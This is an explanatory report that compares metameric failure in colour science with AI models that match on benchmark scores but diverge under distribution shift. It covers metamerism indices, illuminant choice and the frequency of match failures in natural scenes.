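# Do models that match in testing come apart when conditions change? A comparison with metamerism in colour science

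## What does it mean to match under one condition only?

Two blue fabrics can match in daylight and look plainly different under a tungsten lamp. Colour scientists call such a match metameric and its breakdown metameric failure. Similarly, two AI models can get the same score on a test and then behave differently when their inputs change. This matters to anyone who chooses a model, or swaps one for another, based on test scores. Colour scientists can measure how fragile a match is before it fails, but it is much less clear whether anyone can do the same for a pair of models.

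### Why a colour match depends on the light

Eng, Martin and Bhagwandin (2009), in *Analysis of Metameric Blue Fibers and Their Forensic Significance*, studied pairs of blue swatches that matched under D65, a standard description of average daylight. The cotton and polyester pairs contained different dyes, while the nylon, silk and wool pairs contained the same dyes in different proportions. D65 is an illuminant, meaning a light described by how much power it has at each wavelength. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which sets the standards for measuring light and colour, defines D65 and illuminant A in *Colorimetry* (2022). Illuminant A represents an ordinary tungsten-filament bulb and has far more power at the red end of the spectrum than at the blue end.

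Chow, Chan and Chong (1998), in *Colour Difference Of Illuminant Metamerism*, measured 55 metameric pairs of cotton knit under D65, illuminant A and TL84, a fluorescent light common in shops. They attributed the differences that appeared under illuminant A and TL84 to the colour coordinates, not lightness. In other words, one fabric turned redder, greener, yellower or bluer than its partner without turning darker.

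At each wavelength, the light reaching the eye is the lamp's power multiplied by the fabric's reflectance, the fraction of that light the fabric reflects. Recording the resulting spectrum in one-nanometre steps takes about 400 numbers. The eye reduces these to three, as Robertson (1992) explains in *Color Perception*, one for each type of cone, the colour receptors in the retina.

A cone in effect counts photons. According to Brainard and Stockman, in *Colorimetry*, a photon's wavelength affects how likely a cone is to absorb it, but every absorbed photon has the same effect. A single cone therefore responds the same way to a change in wavelength as to a suitable change in brightness, and people see colour only by comparing the counts from the three types of cone.

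Suppose an eye has a single receptor that responds equally to short and long wavelengths. One fabric reflects 60% of the short-wave light and 40% of the long-wave light, and another does the reverse. Under a lamp that gives 100 units of each, both fabrics reflect 100 units in total, so they match. Under a lamp that gives 50 units of short-wave and 150 units of long-wave light, the first fabric reflects 30 + 60 = 90 units and the second 20 + 90 = 110, so they no longer match. They matched under the first lamp only because their differences happened to cancel in that light. For a human eye, the differences must cancel for all three cone types at once, but fabrics can differ at 400 or so wavelengths, so there are many ways for this to happen.

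The same holds for lights seen directly. In Robertson's example, a mixture of about 6 watts of light at 540 nanometres and about 25 watts at 650 has the same effect on the cones as about 10 watts at 580, so the brain cannot tell the two apart. Printing, photography and television almost always rely on such matches to reproduce colours.

Metamers are two stimuli with different spectra that look the same to a given observer under a given light. The official definition, in the CIE's entry *metamerism*, requires the two to have equal tristimulus values "in a specified colorimetric system". Tristimulus values are three numbers calculated from a spectrum using the sensitivities of a standard observer, so the definition makes every match relative to a particular observer.

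Several kinds of change can break a metameric match. A change of light has the greatest practical importance, according to ISO's *Analytical colorimetry* (2024). This is why two fabrics that a shopper matches in a store can clash at home. A dyer makes the match under a reference illuminant and checks it under a test illuminant, and the colour difference under the test illuminant is the metamerism index. The light on a surface can also change without a change of lamp. Morimoto, Linhares and colleagues (2024) point out in *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* that a surface outdoors picks up more sunlight at one tilt and more skylight at another, so tilting a matched pair can be enough to break the match.

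A change of observer can also break a match, because colour sensitivity varies from person to person, with colour blindness as the extreme case. A change in how much of the field of view the samples fill can do the same. The ISO standard distinguishes a field of 2 degrees, roughly a thumbnail at arm's length, from one of 10 degrees, and notes that viewing the same samples from a different distance may alter the result. Viewing angle can matter too, since some finishes, such as pearlescent car paint, match from one angle and differ from another. ISO mentions this case but treats it as a separate phenomenon. The standard uses "metamerism" for all the kinds it covers, whereas RMIT's *Metamerism*, a university textbook, uses the clearer term "metameric failure" when a match breaks down.

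### Two models with the same score

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from those of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. It did no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned where stars appear but nothing useful about their shape.

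As long as the old layout holds, a second network that relies on shape instead of location would give the same answers. If someone placed the shapes at random, the location network would be right about half the time, so the two networks would disagree on about half of the pictures.

Shape is the intended feature here, but location and size vary with it in the data. The moons were smaller than the stars, so a network could have solved the task by counting white pixels. Varying the size of the shapes would reveal a network that counts pixels but not one that relies on location, while moving the shapes would do the opposite. Changing the inputs, like changing the lamp, reveals some differences and leaves others hidden.

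The problem also occurs outside toy pictures. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

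In machine learning, the evaluation distribution is the population of inputs from which a model's test cases come, such as star and moon pictures with the old layout. A distribution shift is a change from that population to a different one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good test scores and provides no basis for choosing between them. They use stress tests, which evaluate models on inputs designed to probe a property that the ordinary test set does not check, and they report large differences even between models whose training differed only in its random seed. In this report, a split is a difference in behaviour that appears between matched models after a distribution shift.

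Models can also fail under changed conditions without splitting, because a split requires test data on which a good rule and a poor one do equally well. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Those marks may carry information that the rest of the image lacks. If so, a model that ignored them would score worse on the ordinary test and would not match the classifier. Models trained for the best score would all rely on the ink and fail together without it.

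### Two kinds of match

"The same score" is ambiguous. Two models have an aggregate match if their average scores on the evaluation distribution are the same, even though they may err on different cases. They have a case-by-case match if they give the same output on every or nearly every input from that distribution. Two models that each answer seven out of ten questions correctly may miss the same three, or they may each miss a different three and so disagree on six.

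*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) examined where real language models fall in that range, using MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines. Models with similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions, and among models with accuracy above 60% the range was still 16% to 38%. Noise does not explain the disagreement, because the prompts were identical and the models' answers involved no random sampling. However, the maximum possible disagreement shrinks as accuracy rises. Two models at 90% can disagree on at most 20% of questions, so these figures may not apply to stronger models.

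This kind of disagreement can do damage even when the inputs stay the same. Yang and Wang simulated two AI annotators that read patients' notes for side effects of a drug. The first missed 25% of the true cases among patients who had taken the drug and 1% among the rest. The second missed 3% and 30%, respectively. Their overall accuracies were almost equal, at 93.6% and 93.8%. But when the drug's true effect was 1.0, the first annotator's labels gave an estimate of 0.37, which made the drug look safer than it was, while the second's gave 1.43, which made it look more dangerous.

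Models that differ only through chance in training can match in overall accuracy yet disagree on individual cases. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained medical image classifiers in groups of 50, identical except for the random starting weights of the last layer. Apart from two models in one group, statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy within any group. Yet some diagnoses depended on which of the 50 models was used. The share of samples on which at least one model disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% in one group of blood-cell classifiers to 50% in one group of breast-ultrasound classifiers. Two models picked at random would disagree less often than that. The measured accuracies were also not always close. In another breast-ultrasound group they differed by up to 16%, though there were too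 few samples to rule out chance as the reason.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate a case-by-case match with a simple epidemic model, which they fitted to simulated infection counts from early in an outbreak. Its two unknowns are β, the rate at which the disease passes between people, and D, the average time a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 1.05 per day with D = 1 day and β = 0.10 per day with D = 20 days both give a growth rate of 0.05 per day, and hence the same early curve. At the peak of the outbreak, however, the model's equations give about 0.1% of the population infected at once for the first pair and about 15% for the second. The models that D'Amour and colleagues fitted likewise agreed on all the observed data but forecast peaks orders of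 magnitude apart.

The kind of match affects how well we can predict where models will diverge. Models that match only in aggregate already disagree on particular cases before any shift, and breaking down the ordinary test results by subgroup may show where problems will arise. An exact case-by-case match gives no such clue, because any breakdown of the results is the same for both models. Metamers resemble the case-by-case match because the observer sees no difference between them under the reference illuminant.

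### What there is to predict

The comparison with colour is an analogy, and it may turn out to be a poor one. No established literature applies "metameric failure" to pairs of models. Researchers already use the term "model metamer", but with a different meaning. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) takes the idea from earlier work by Feather and colleagues, in which a model metamer is a synthetic input, optimised to produce the same activations in a chosen layer of a network as some reference input. That pair is two inputs to one network, whereas the two fabrics correspond to two models given the same test.

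If the analogy is useful, it should help answer three questions. Do matched models behave differently when their inputs change? If they do, can anyone predict the size and direction of the difference, such as which model will do worse? And does it help to examine the models' internals, meaning their weights, activations and computations?

For fabrics, it helps a great deal to measure more than the visible match. Eng and colleagues could easily tell their matching blues apart by their absorbance spectra when the dyes differed, and could also do so when only the proportions differed, provided they differed enough. Anyone who knows a fabric's reflectance and a lamp's spectrum can calculate the fabric's colour under that lamp without switching it on. With a model, one can run it on the new inputs if they are available. It is harder to predict what the model will do when they are not yet available,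 and it is uncertain whether its weights and activations can be used for this as a spectrum can for a fabric.

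## How does colour science measure the fragility of a match?

Colour scientists can use the arithmetic that gives a fabric's colour under a lamp to work out which differences between two matching fabrics are invisible under that lamp, and how visible those differences will become under another.

### Differences that cancel out

The CIE's three tristimulus values, X, Y and Z, are weighted sums over wavelength. For a surface with reflectance ρ(λ) at wavelength λ, the first is

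X = k Σ S(λ) x̄(λ) ρ(λ) Δλ

Here S is the power of the light, x̄ is a sensitivity curve of the standard observer and Δλ is the step between measured wavelengths. The constant k scales the values so that a perfect white has a Y of 100. Y and Z have the same form, with ȳ and z̄ in place of x̄. All three curves are mixtures of the sensitivities of the three cone types, so equal tristimulus values mean equal cone responses for that observer.

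The lamp and the observer enter the sum only through the weights that multiply ρ. Suppose someone measures a fabric every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700. Its reflectance is then a list of 31 numbers, and the weights form a matrix A with 31 rows and three columns, one column each for X, Y and Z. The three sums become

t = Aᵀρ

where t holds the tristimulus values and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.

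Two fabrics match when Aᵀρ₁ = Aᵀρ₂, or equivalently Aᵀ(ρ₁ − ρ₂) = 0. This means the difference between their reflectances lies in the null space of Aᵀ, the set of all lists that the weights turn into three zeros. Three equations constrain 31 numbers, so the null space has 28 dimensions. *Colors and Things* (Koenderink, van Doorn and Gegenfurtner, 2020) describes humans as blind to the composition of light except for three degrees of freedom.

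Real fabrics have only a small part of this freedom, because a reflectance cannot fall below zero and most reflectance curves are smooth. Brainard and Stockman describe an analysis in which the colour scientist Jozef Cohen found that mixtures of four basic curves closely approximated the reflectances of a large set of coloured papers. If the approximation were exact, the papers could differ in only four dimensions, and the three equations would leave one dimension of invisible difference. How much the reflectances of matching surfaces can differ therefore depends on the variety of surfaces as well as on the eye.

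### Splitting a spectrum in two

A member of the null space is called a metameric black, a name the colour scientist Günter Wyszecki chose because such a spectrum has the same tristimulus values as no light. It must have both positive and negative parts for its contributions to cancel, so no real surface or lamp can have this spectrum, and it appears only as a difference between two spectra. The colour researcher Jim Worthey gives the example of three LEDs whose mixture matches D65. Subtracting the D65 spectrum from the mixture's spectrum leaves a curve that crosses zero and has no colour.

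Any reflectance is the sum of a metameric black and a fundamental, the part that produces the colour. Cohen and a colleague, Kappauf, worked out how to separate them with a projection matrix:

R = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

The fundamental is Rρ, and the metameric black is the remainder, ρ − Rρ. Because AᵀR = AᵀA(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ = Aᵀ, the fundamental has the same tristimulus values as the whole reflectance, and the black's tristimulus values are all zero. The fundamental depends on ρ only through Aᵀρ, so metamers share the same fundamental and differ only in their blacks.

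The single-receptor eye from the previous section makes this easy to check. One fabric reflected 60% of the short-wave light and 40% of the long-wave light, and the other did the reverse. With equal weights, every entry of R is ½, so R replaces each fabric's two reflectances with their average. Both fabrics therefore have the fundamental (50, 50), and their blacks are (+10, −10) and (−10, +10). Under the lamp that gives 100 units of each kind of light, the blacks contribute nothing. Under the lamp that gives 50 units of short-wave light and 150 of long-wave light, the fundamental contributes 25 + 75 = 100 units. The first fabric's black contributes 5 − 15 = −10 units and the second's contributes −5 + 15 = +10, so the totals are 90 and 110, as found earlier.

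A change of lamp changes S(λ) and therefore every weight in A. If δ is the difference between two metamers and B is the matrix of weights for the new lamp, their tristimulus values under that lamp differ by Bᵀδ. This is zero only if δ also lies in the null space of Bᵀ, so a metameric black is black only for a particular lamp and observer. The first edition of ISO's standard on metamerism (ISO, 2020) therefore labels both parts of a reflectance "for the reference illuminant".

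The size of the difference between two fabrics' reflectance spectra doesn't reliably predict how badly their match will fail under a new lamp. The fabrics could differ greatly at wavelengths where the cones hardly respond and still match under any ordinary lamp. The match fails only if the new lamp shifts more of its light towards wavelengths where the fabrics differ and the eye is sensitive.

### From two spectra to an index

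ISO uses D65 as the reference illuminant except in special cases. The test illuminant depends on the application, but the default is illuminant A or a fluorescent light such as FL11. A subscript on the index shows which test illuminant was used, as in M_A. The calculation uses the standard observer for a 10-degree field.

Tristimulus values are a poor measure of how different two colours look, so the next step is to convert them to CIELAB, a set of coordinates in which distance roughly tracks visible difference:

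L* = 116 f(Y/Yₙ) − 16

a* = 500 [f(X/Xₙ) − f(Y/Yₙ)]

b* = 200 [f(Y/Yₙ) − f(Z/Zₙ)]

The function f is the cube root, except for very dark colours. L* is lightness, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. Xₙ, Yₙ and Zₙ are the values of a perfect white under the same light. Dividing by them roughly corrects for the eye's adaptation to the lamp. The adjustment is large because Zₙ, which depends mostly on the amount of blue light, is 107.32 under D65 but 35.20 under illuminant A.

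The metamerism index is the straight-line distance between the two samples under the test illuminant:

M = √(ΔL*² + Δa*² + Δb*²)

This is enough for a pair that matches exactly under D65, but manufacturing is imprecise, and many pairs already differ slightly under that reference illuminant. ISO calls this case paramerism. The two samples' fundamentals differ as well as their blacks, so the distance under the test light includes both the original mismatch and the one caused by the change of light. To separate them, the standard replaces one sample with a virtual sample, adjusted mathematically to match the other exactly under D65. It describes three ways to make the adjustment.

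The documentation of Colour, an open-source Python library, includes a pair of dark yellowish green samples that shows how they compare. Below, "target" and "copy" replace ISO's terms "standard" and "sample". The target and the copy are 3.01 CIELAB units apart under D65 and 4.63 under illuminant A. Since they already differ under D65, the question is how much of the 4.63 to attribute to the change of light.

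The additive correction in ISO (2023), the final draft of the current edition, subtracts each coordinate's difference under D65 from its difference under the test light. On the green–red axis, the copy is 1.45 units redder than the target under D65 and 2.07 units greener under illuminant A. The correction therefore treats the 3.52-unit shift towards green as the effect of the change in light. This assumes that the mismatch already present under D65 would have the same size and direction under illuminant A.

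The multiplicative correction, which the CIE uses in its colorimetry standard, assumes a constant ratio instead. Under D65 the copy's Z is 5.54 and the target's is 5.07, so the correction multiplies the copy's Z under illuminant A by 5.07/5.54, or about 0.915. After doing the same for X and Y, it converts the results to CIELAB.

The spectral correction works on the reflectances. It keeps the copy's metameric black and swaps its fundamental for the target's:

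ρ_virtual = Rρ_target + (I − R)ρ_copy

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, and R is calculated from the D65 weights. The virtual copy then matches the target exactly under D65, and any difference under illuminant A comes from the metameric blacks.

| Correction for the mismatch under D65 | Difference under illuminant A |
|---|---|
| None | 4.63 |
| Additive, on CIELAB coordinates | 3.83 |
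| Additive, on tristimulus values | 4.69 |
| Multiplicative, on CIELAB coordinates | 3.98 |
| Multiplicative, on tristimulus values | 3.79 |
| Spectral, on reflectances | 3.48 |

ISO regards the spectral correction as more fundamental because the other two often fail to separate the old mismatch from the new one. Those two corrections start from colour coordinates, but working out how the old mismatch would look in a different light requires the reflectances. For this pair, the old mismatch calculated from the reflectances is roughly 2.5 units under illuminant A, while the additive correction assumes that it stays at 3.01.

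The additive correction does worst on raw tristimulus values, where it makes the difference slightly larger than no correction would. Under D65, the copy's Z exceeds the target's by 0.47. Illuminant A has so little blue light that the same relative excess would be only about 0.15, but the correction still subtracts the full 0.47. As a result, the copy's Z under illuminant A goes from 0.27 too high to 0.21 too low. According to Colour's documentation, ISO recommends the additive correction for CIELAB coordinates and the multiplicative one for tristimulus values.

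Even the spectral correction involves a convention. Many virtual samples would match the target under D65, and R gives the one whose reflectance differs least from the copy's, measured by the sum of squared differences. A dyer correcting the real fabric would have to adjust its dyes, which would probably change the metameric black too.

### Why the two greens come apart

Colour lists both reflectances in full. They differ most obviously at the red end, where the copy reflects about 4% of the light at 700 nanometres and the target about 18%. Illuminant A has about twice as much power at 700 nanometres as at 560, while D65 has nearly 30% less.

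But the eye barely responds to light at 700 nanometres. When the difference is weighted by the observer's sensitivity, wavelengths from 610 to 670 nanometres account for about nine-tenths of the red end's effect on X, and 700 nanometres accounts for less than 2%.

The curves cross four times between 400 and 700 nanometres, so each sample reflects more than the other in some regions. Under D65, the target's higher reflectance in the red adds about 0.8 to its X compared with the copy's, and its higher reflectance in the green adds about 0.4. Its lower reflectance in the yellow and orange subtracts about 1.2, and the differences in the blue nearly cancel each other, so the two samples have almost the same X. Under illuminant A, the red and green differences add about 1.6 and 0.3, while the yellow and orange difference subtracts about 1.5. The target's X is then about 0.4 higher than the copy's,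 which makes the copy look greener. Their relative lightness barely changes, as with most of the cotton pairs in the study by Chow and colleagues.

Under D65 the metameric black makes up more than 99% of the squared difference between the two reflectances. The small remainder is visible and amounts to a colour difference of 3.01 CIELAB units.

### How large is a difference of 3.48?

*Colour* gives 2.3 CIELAB units as the smallest difference an observer can notice. By its scale, inexperienced observers notice differences of 2 to 3.5 units, and a difference of 3.5 to 5 is clear. An index of 3.48 is about one and a half times the threshold and falls just short of a clear difference. SPIE's *Field Guide to Visual and Ophthalmic Optics* puts the threshold at one unit, which would make the index about three and a half times the threshold. On either scale, someone comparing the two greens side by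 side would probably see the difference. They would probably also see the difference of 3.01 units under D65, so the pair was not a good match even under that light.

The thresholds differ partly because the same distance in CIELAB can be easy to see between two greys and hard to see between two vivid oranges. ISO uses CIELAB only as an example and advises using a newer formula in practice, such as CIEDE2000, whose distances correspond more closely to the differences people see.

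The choice of formula affects how well the index agrees with what people see. Kuo (1995), in *Quantification of Metamerism and Colour Constancy*, prepared 76 pairs of wool samples and collected 20 visual judgements of them under each of seven lamps. Observers rated the differences against a scale of greys. CMC, BFD and CIE94, three formulas newer than CIELAB, predicted the ratings best, and Kuo judged their precision satisfactory compared with how much observers typically vary. This is good evidence that an index calculated from spectra can predict what people will see, at least for wool and ordinary lamps.

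### A change of observer

The matrix A contains both the observer's sensitivity curves and the lamp's spectrum, so changing the observer changes the weights, just as changing the lamp does. CIE's *Special metamerism index* (1989) describes the resulting mismatches as inevitable among real observers with normal colour vision and gives a method for measuring them.

The method keeps the same lamp but replaces the standard observer with a "standard deviate observer". CIE defines this as an observer whose curves differ from the standard ones by specified amounts, chosen to produce differences typical of those between real people with normal vision. The index for a change of observer is the colour difference the deviate observer would see. CIE's *Values of the first deviation function* (2018) lists a set of these amounts by wavelength. According to Sarkar's *CIE Special Metamerism Index* (2016),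 the method's designers intended it to estimate both the average mismatch among observers and its range.

The CIE also suggests using the observer index to judge how much illuminant metamerism is acceptable in everyday life, presumably because no pair of metamers matches for every observer, so people already live with mismatches of this size.

The index's accuracy depends on how closely the deviate observer resembles the people it represents. Kuo derived a new deviate observer and tested it on the wool pairs and on another researcher's data. It predicted the visual results more accurately than the CIE's version. IEC's *Multimedia systems and equipment* (2023) describes a more recent method for electronic displays, which replaces the single deviate observer with sets of individual sensitivity curves. Its example data cover twelve age groups, from 22 to 77, and its worked example reports results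 for seven colours in each group. A manufacturer can then identify which viewers would notice a mismatch that an average might hide.

### What one number leaves out

An index of 3.48 gives the size of a colour difference but not its direction. The formula squares the changes in lightness, redness and yellowness before adding them, so a copy that turns greener can have the same index as one that turns bluer. The separate coordinates used in the calculation show the direction, but they can't be recovered from the index alone.

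The index also doesn't show which sample changed. In Colour's example, the target moves about 4.3 CIELAB units between D65 and illuminant A, mostly towards red, while the copy moves about 3.3 units, mostly towards blue. The index would be the same if one sample had not moved and the other had moved by the full difference. A single sample's ability to keep its colour from one lamp to another is a separate property called colour constancy, which Kuo measured in another experiment with 240 wool samples.

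A low metamerism index under one test light also doesn't guarantee a low index under another. A pair of samples that matches under D65 could score zero under illuminant A and still mismatch under a fluorescent lamp. With measurements at 31 wavelengths, matching under both D65 and illuminant A imposes six equations, which leaves 25 dimensions in which the samples' reflectances can differ without a visible difference under either light.

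A match can be guaranteed under a whole family of lights if the family is simple enough. Brainard and Stockman note that the CIE describes natural daylight as a mixture of three basic spectra. Because tristimulus values are weighted sums, a pair that matches under each of the three spectra must match under every mixture of them. Matching under all three requires nine equations, one for each of the three tristimulus values under each spectrum. The guarantee does not cover lights outside the family.

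All these calculations also assume that a surface's reflectance stays the same when the lamp changes. Fluorescent dyes break this assumption because they absorb light at some wavelengths and emit it at others, so the light leaving the fabric at one wavelength depends on how much arrives at another. ISO warns that measuring fluorescent samples under only one illuminant will produce an incorrect index.

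## How are test lights chosen, and how often do matches fail?

Any two surfaces whose reflectances differ at a wavelength the eye responds to will look different under some light. Under a lamp that emitted only at 700 nanometres, the target in the previous section's pair of dark green samples would be more than four times as bright as the copy. But people don't buy cloth or paint to look at under such a lamp. A manufacturer who rejected every pair that failed under some conceivable light would reject every metameric match, so the choice of test light determines which failures count.

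### Lights people are likely to use

The reference illuminant D65 and ISO's default test lights, illuminant A and FL11, have very different spectra. D65's power is fairly even between 400 and 700 nanometres, with somewhat more in the blue. According to the CIE, illuminant A has the spectrum of an ideal glowing body at about 2,856 kelvins. Its power rises smoothly from 400 to 700 nanometres, increasing about thirteenfold. FL11's power is concentrated in a few narrow peaks, the largest of them near 545 and 610 nanometres. Its overall colour lies between those of the other two.

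The two test lights reveal mismatches in different pairs. Illuminant A shifts weight gradually from the blue end of the spectrum to the red, so it exposes pairs in which one sample reflects more than the other over one broad stretch and less over another. When the two reflectances cross every 20 or 30 nanometres, the differences still cancel under Illuminant A because its smooth spectrum gives neighbouring wavelengths nearly the same weight. FL11 can give one wavelength many times the weight of its neighbour, which disrupts the cancellation.

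Konica Minolta's *Understanding Standard Illuminants in Color Measurement*, a guide from an instrument maker, advises manufacturers choosing a test light to consider where the product will be used or sold. On that reasoning, products sold in a shop that has replaced its fluorescent tubes with LEDs need to be tested under an LED spectrum. Foster, Amano and colleagues (2006), in *Frequency of metamerism in natural scenes*, used only daylights, not fluorescent lamps, because daylight is the relevant light for outdoor vision.

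### Lights designed to reveal a known difference

Food inspectors, by contrast, need a light that shows up something already known to be a risk. Nakauchi, Himeno and Nishino (2011), in *An Efficient Designing Method of Spectral Distribution of Illuminant for the Enhancement*, designed a light for spotting bits of leaf, branch and stone in blueberry jam, where they are especially hard to see.

They started with a set of lights that had the same colour but different spectra. Any mixture of these lights keeps that colour, so they could vary the spectrum and search for the mixture that gave the largest colour difference between the jam and the debris. They calculated the differences with CIECAM02, a model of how colours appear under different lighting. When they produced the best spectrum with a special light source, the debris stood out more clearly from the jam.

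The search works only because the designer already knows how jam, leaf, branch and stone reflect light. The same lamp might fail to reveal a piece of plastic that nobody had measured. Estimating how often someone would overlook a leaf in an ordinary kitchen requires testing under kitchen light, because the designer chose this lamp's spectrum to be unusually revealing.

### Lamps that imitate daylight

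D65 is a table of numbers, and no lamp reproduces it exactly. Inspectors who compare samples by eye use daylight simulators, lamps that approximate it. *Studies of Practical Daylight Simulators for Industrial Colour Quality Control* covers three kinds: tungsten lamps with filters, xenon lamps with filters, and fluorescent lamps. If a simulator's spectrum differs from D65, samples that match in the inspection booth may not match outdoors.

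ISO/CIE's *Standard method of assessing the spectral quality of daylight simulators* (2024) sets out how to grade these lamps. The lamp's colour must first be within 0.015 of that of the daylight it imitates on a standard chromaticity diagram, which plots colour without regard to brightness. This check is weak on its own, because the three-LED mixture described in the previous section has exactly the colour of D65 and would pass, although its spectrum is very different.

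The next step therefore reverses the dyer's test and uses matching pairs to assess the lamp. The pairs are virtual specimens, defined by numbers, that the CIE specifies as matching under the daylight illuminant for the 10-degree standard observer. An assessor measures the lamp's spectrum and calculates how much the colours in each pair differ under that lamp. The result is an index for the visible range, and a large value means that the lamp is a poor substitute for daylight.

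These pairs cannot show whether the lamp emits the right amount of ultraviolet, because the eye does not see ultraviolet and ordinary dyes do not convert it to visible light. But the brighteners in many white fabrics are fluorescent dyes that absorb ultraviolet and emit blue light. If only one of two white shirts contains a brightener, the shirts could match under a lamp without ultraviolet and look different in the sun. More generally, a lamp that emits no light in some band cannot reveal differences in how surfaces respond to that band.

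For this reason ISO/CIE adds a second index, based on pairs of virtual specimens in which one is fluorescent and the other is not. Under true daylight, the light reflected and emitted by the fluorescent specimen adds up to the same spectrum as the light from its partner. If the simulator has too little ultraviolet, the fluorescent specimen emits too little light and the pair no longer matches. Too much ultraviolet causes a mismatch in the opposite direction.

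### How often a change of spectrum breaks a match

A metamerism index measures how badly one pair fails to match under one test light, but not how common such failures are. To estimate how common they are, Foster and colleagues used 50 hyperspectral images of woods, fields, rocks and buildings in northern Portugal. Hyperspectral images record a spectrum at every pixel. The researchers estimated the reflectance at each pixel and calculated its colour under different simulated daylights. The largest change in daylight was from 25,000 kelvins, the blue light of the north sky, to 4,000 kelvins, the yellowish light of a setting sun.

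In each scene they drew 3,000 pixels at random, which gives N = 4,498,500 pairs. They treated two pixels as matching if their colours differed by less than 0.5 on the CIEDE2000 scale, since no two had exactly equal tristimulus values. Let N₀ be the number of pairs that matched under the first daylight, and N₁ the number of those whose difference under the second exceeded n times the threshold, with n running from 1 to 4. There are then two ways to state how often matches fail:

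- N₁/N is the share of all pairs that match at first and then fail.
- N₁/N₀ is the share of initially matching pairs that fail.

N₁/N ranged from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and N₁/N₀ from about 10⁻² to 10⁻¹. N₁/N is much smaller because two surfaces picked at random hardly ever match. In a typical scene of vegetation, only about 1,200 of the 4.5 million pairs matched under the first daylight. About 760 of those became distinguishable under the second, and about 50 differed by more than four times the threshold.

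By those counts, the rounded range for N₁/N₀ is too low for the most lenient criterion, n = 1. Under that criterion, 30% to 60% of matches failed, depending on the type of scene and the change of daylight. Many of these failures were slight. A pair that moves from just below the threshold to just above it counts as a failure at n = 1, though few people would notice the change. The n = 4 criterion requires a difference of more than 2 CIEDE2000 units, so its figures are a better guide to failures that would matter to a buyer.

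The size of the change in the light also affected how often large failures occurred much more than it affected small ones. Foster and colleagues replaced the largest change with smaller ones, from either extreme to a daylight of 6,500 kelvins, close to D65. Failures at n = 1 fell by roughly a third, while those at n = 4 became about 16 times rarer. Large failures were somewhat more common among plants than among buildings and rocks. The researchers suggest this is because chlorophylls and carotenoids, the main pigments in leaves, absorb light in several separate bands.

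Metamers seem to be infrequent under artificial lights too. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *Color metamerism and the structure of illuminant space*, examined a large set of reflectances under many natural and artificial lights. Metamers were again infrequent, and pairs that matched under one light but looked very different under another were exceedingly rare.

They also used these frequencies to map the lights with non-metric multidimensional scaling, which places items further apart the more dissimilar they are. The method preserves the order of the dissimilarities but not their sizes. Locating a new light on this map can improve forecasts of how likely metamers are under it. These forecasts apply to surfaces in general and do not identify which pairs will fail.

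### Why more matches fail outdoors

A simulated change of daylight applies the same new spectrum to every surface in the scene, but real outdoor light does not change so uniformly. Foster (2025), in *Frequency of mismatching surface colors in the wild*, compared hyperspectral images of 18 outdoor scenes taken between 1 and 15 minutes apart, which captured real changes in sun, clouds and shadows. He drew 500 million pairs of points from each scene and calculated the same two frequencies. As a control, he applied the simulated change from 25,000 to 4,000 kelvins to the same 18 scenes. The medians across scenes were as follows.

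| Change of light | Criterion | Failures among all pairs | Failures among pairs that matched at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated daylight | Above threshold | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 26% |
| Simulated daylight | Above 4 × threshold | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.016% |
| Real, 1–15 minutes | Above threshold | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 63% |
| Real, 1–15 minutes | Above 4 × threshold | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0% |

The real changes broke more than twice as many matches by the lenient criterion and several hundred times as many by the strict one. Yet the spectrum of real daylight hardly changes for most of the day. In one of Foster's examples, the colour temperature of the direct light fell only from 5,615 to 5,345 kelvins in just over an hour and a half. (The simulated figures differ from those of 2006 partly because the scenes and the colour-difference formula were different.)

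Outdoors, the light changes mainly in where it falls. In the same example, two patches on a flat surface matched, stopped matching when the edge of a shadow passed between them, and matched again once it had moved on. Two other patches, which faced in different directions, grew steadily more different as the sun's angle changed. The eye can adapt to a change that affects the whole scene, and Foster's calculations assume that it does so fully, but it cannot correct in the same way for a shadow that covers only one of the surfaces. Such a change can be almost impossible to tell from a real change in the surface by the light alone.

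Foster's outdoor figures therefore include more than metameric failure. Two leaves with identical reflectances count as a failure if one of them falls into shade, and comparing their reflectances could not have predicted this. Even when Foster ignored differences in lightness and compared only redness–greenness and yellowness–blueness, 60% of matches failed by the lenient criterion and 3.5% by the strict one. To check whether large, uniform surfaces had distorted the results, he took only one point from each connected patch of similar colour, which made almost no difference.

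Foster had images of four of the scenes taken over several hours, so he could estimate how failures build up with time. After one minute, about 34% of matches had failed by the lenient criterion and 1% by the strict one. After an hour, 62% and 12% had failed, and after four hours, 76% and 34%. Over these longer intervals, failures reached about 2 × 10⁻³ of all pairs by the lenient criterion, compared with Foster's overall result of roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³.

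The time between images is only a crude predictor of how often matches fail, however, because scenes differ so much. Five of the 18 scenes had images taken three minutes apart. In one of these, Gualtar, 19% of matches failed by the lenient criterion and fewer than 0.1% by the strict one. In another, Ruivães Fern, 98% failed by the lenient criterion and 65% by the strict one.

### The range of colours a match can turn into

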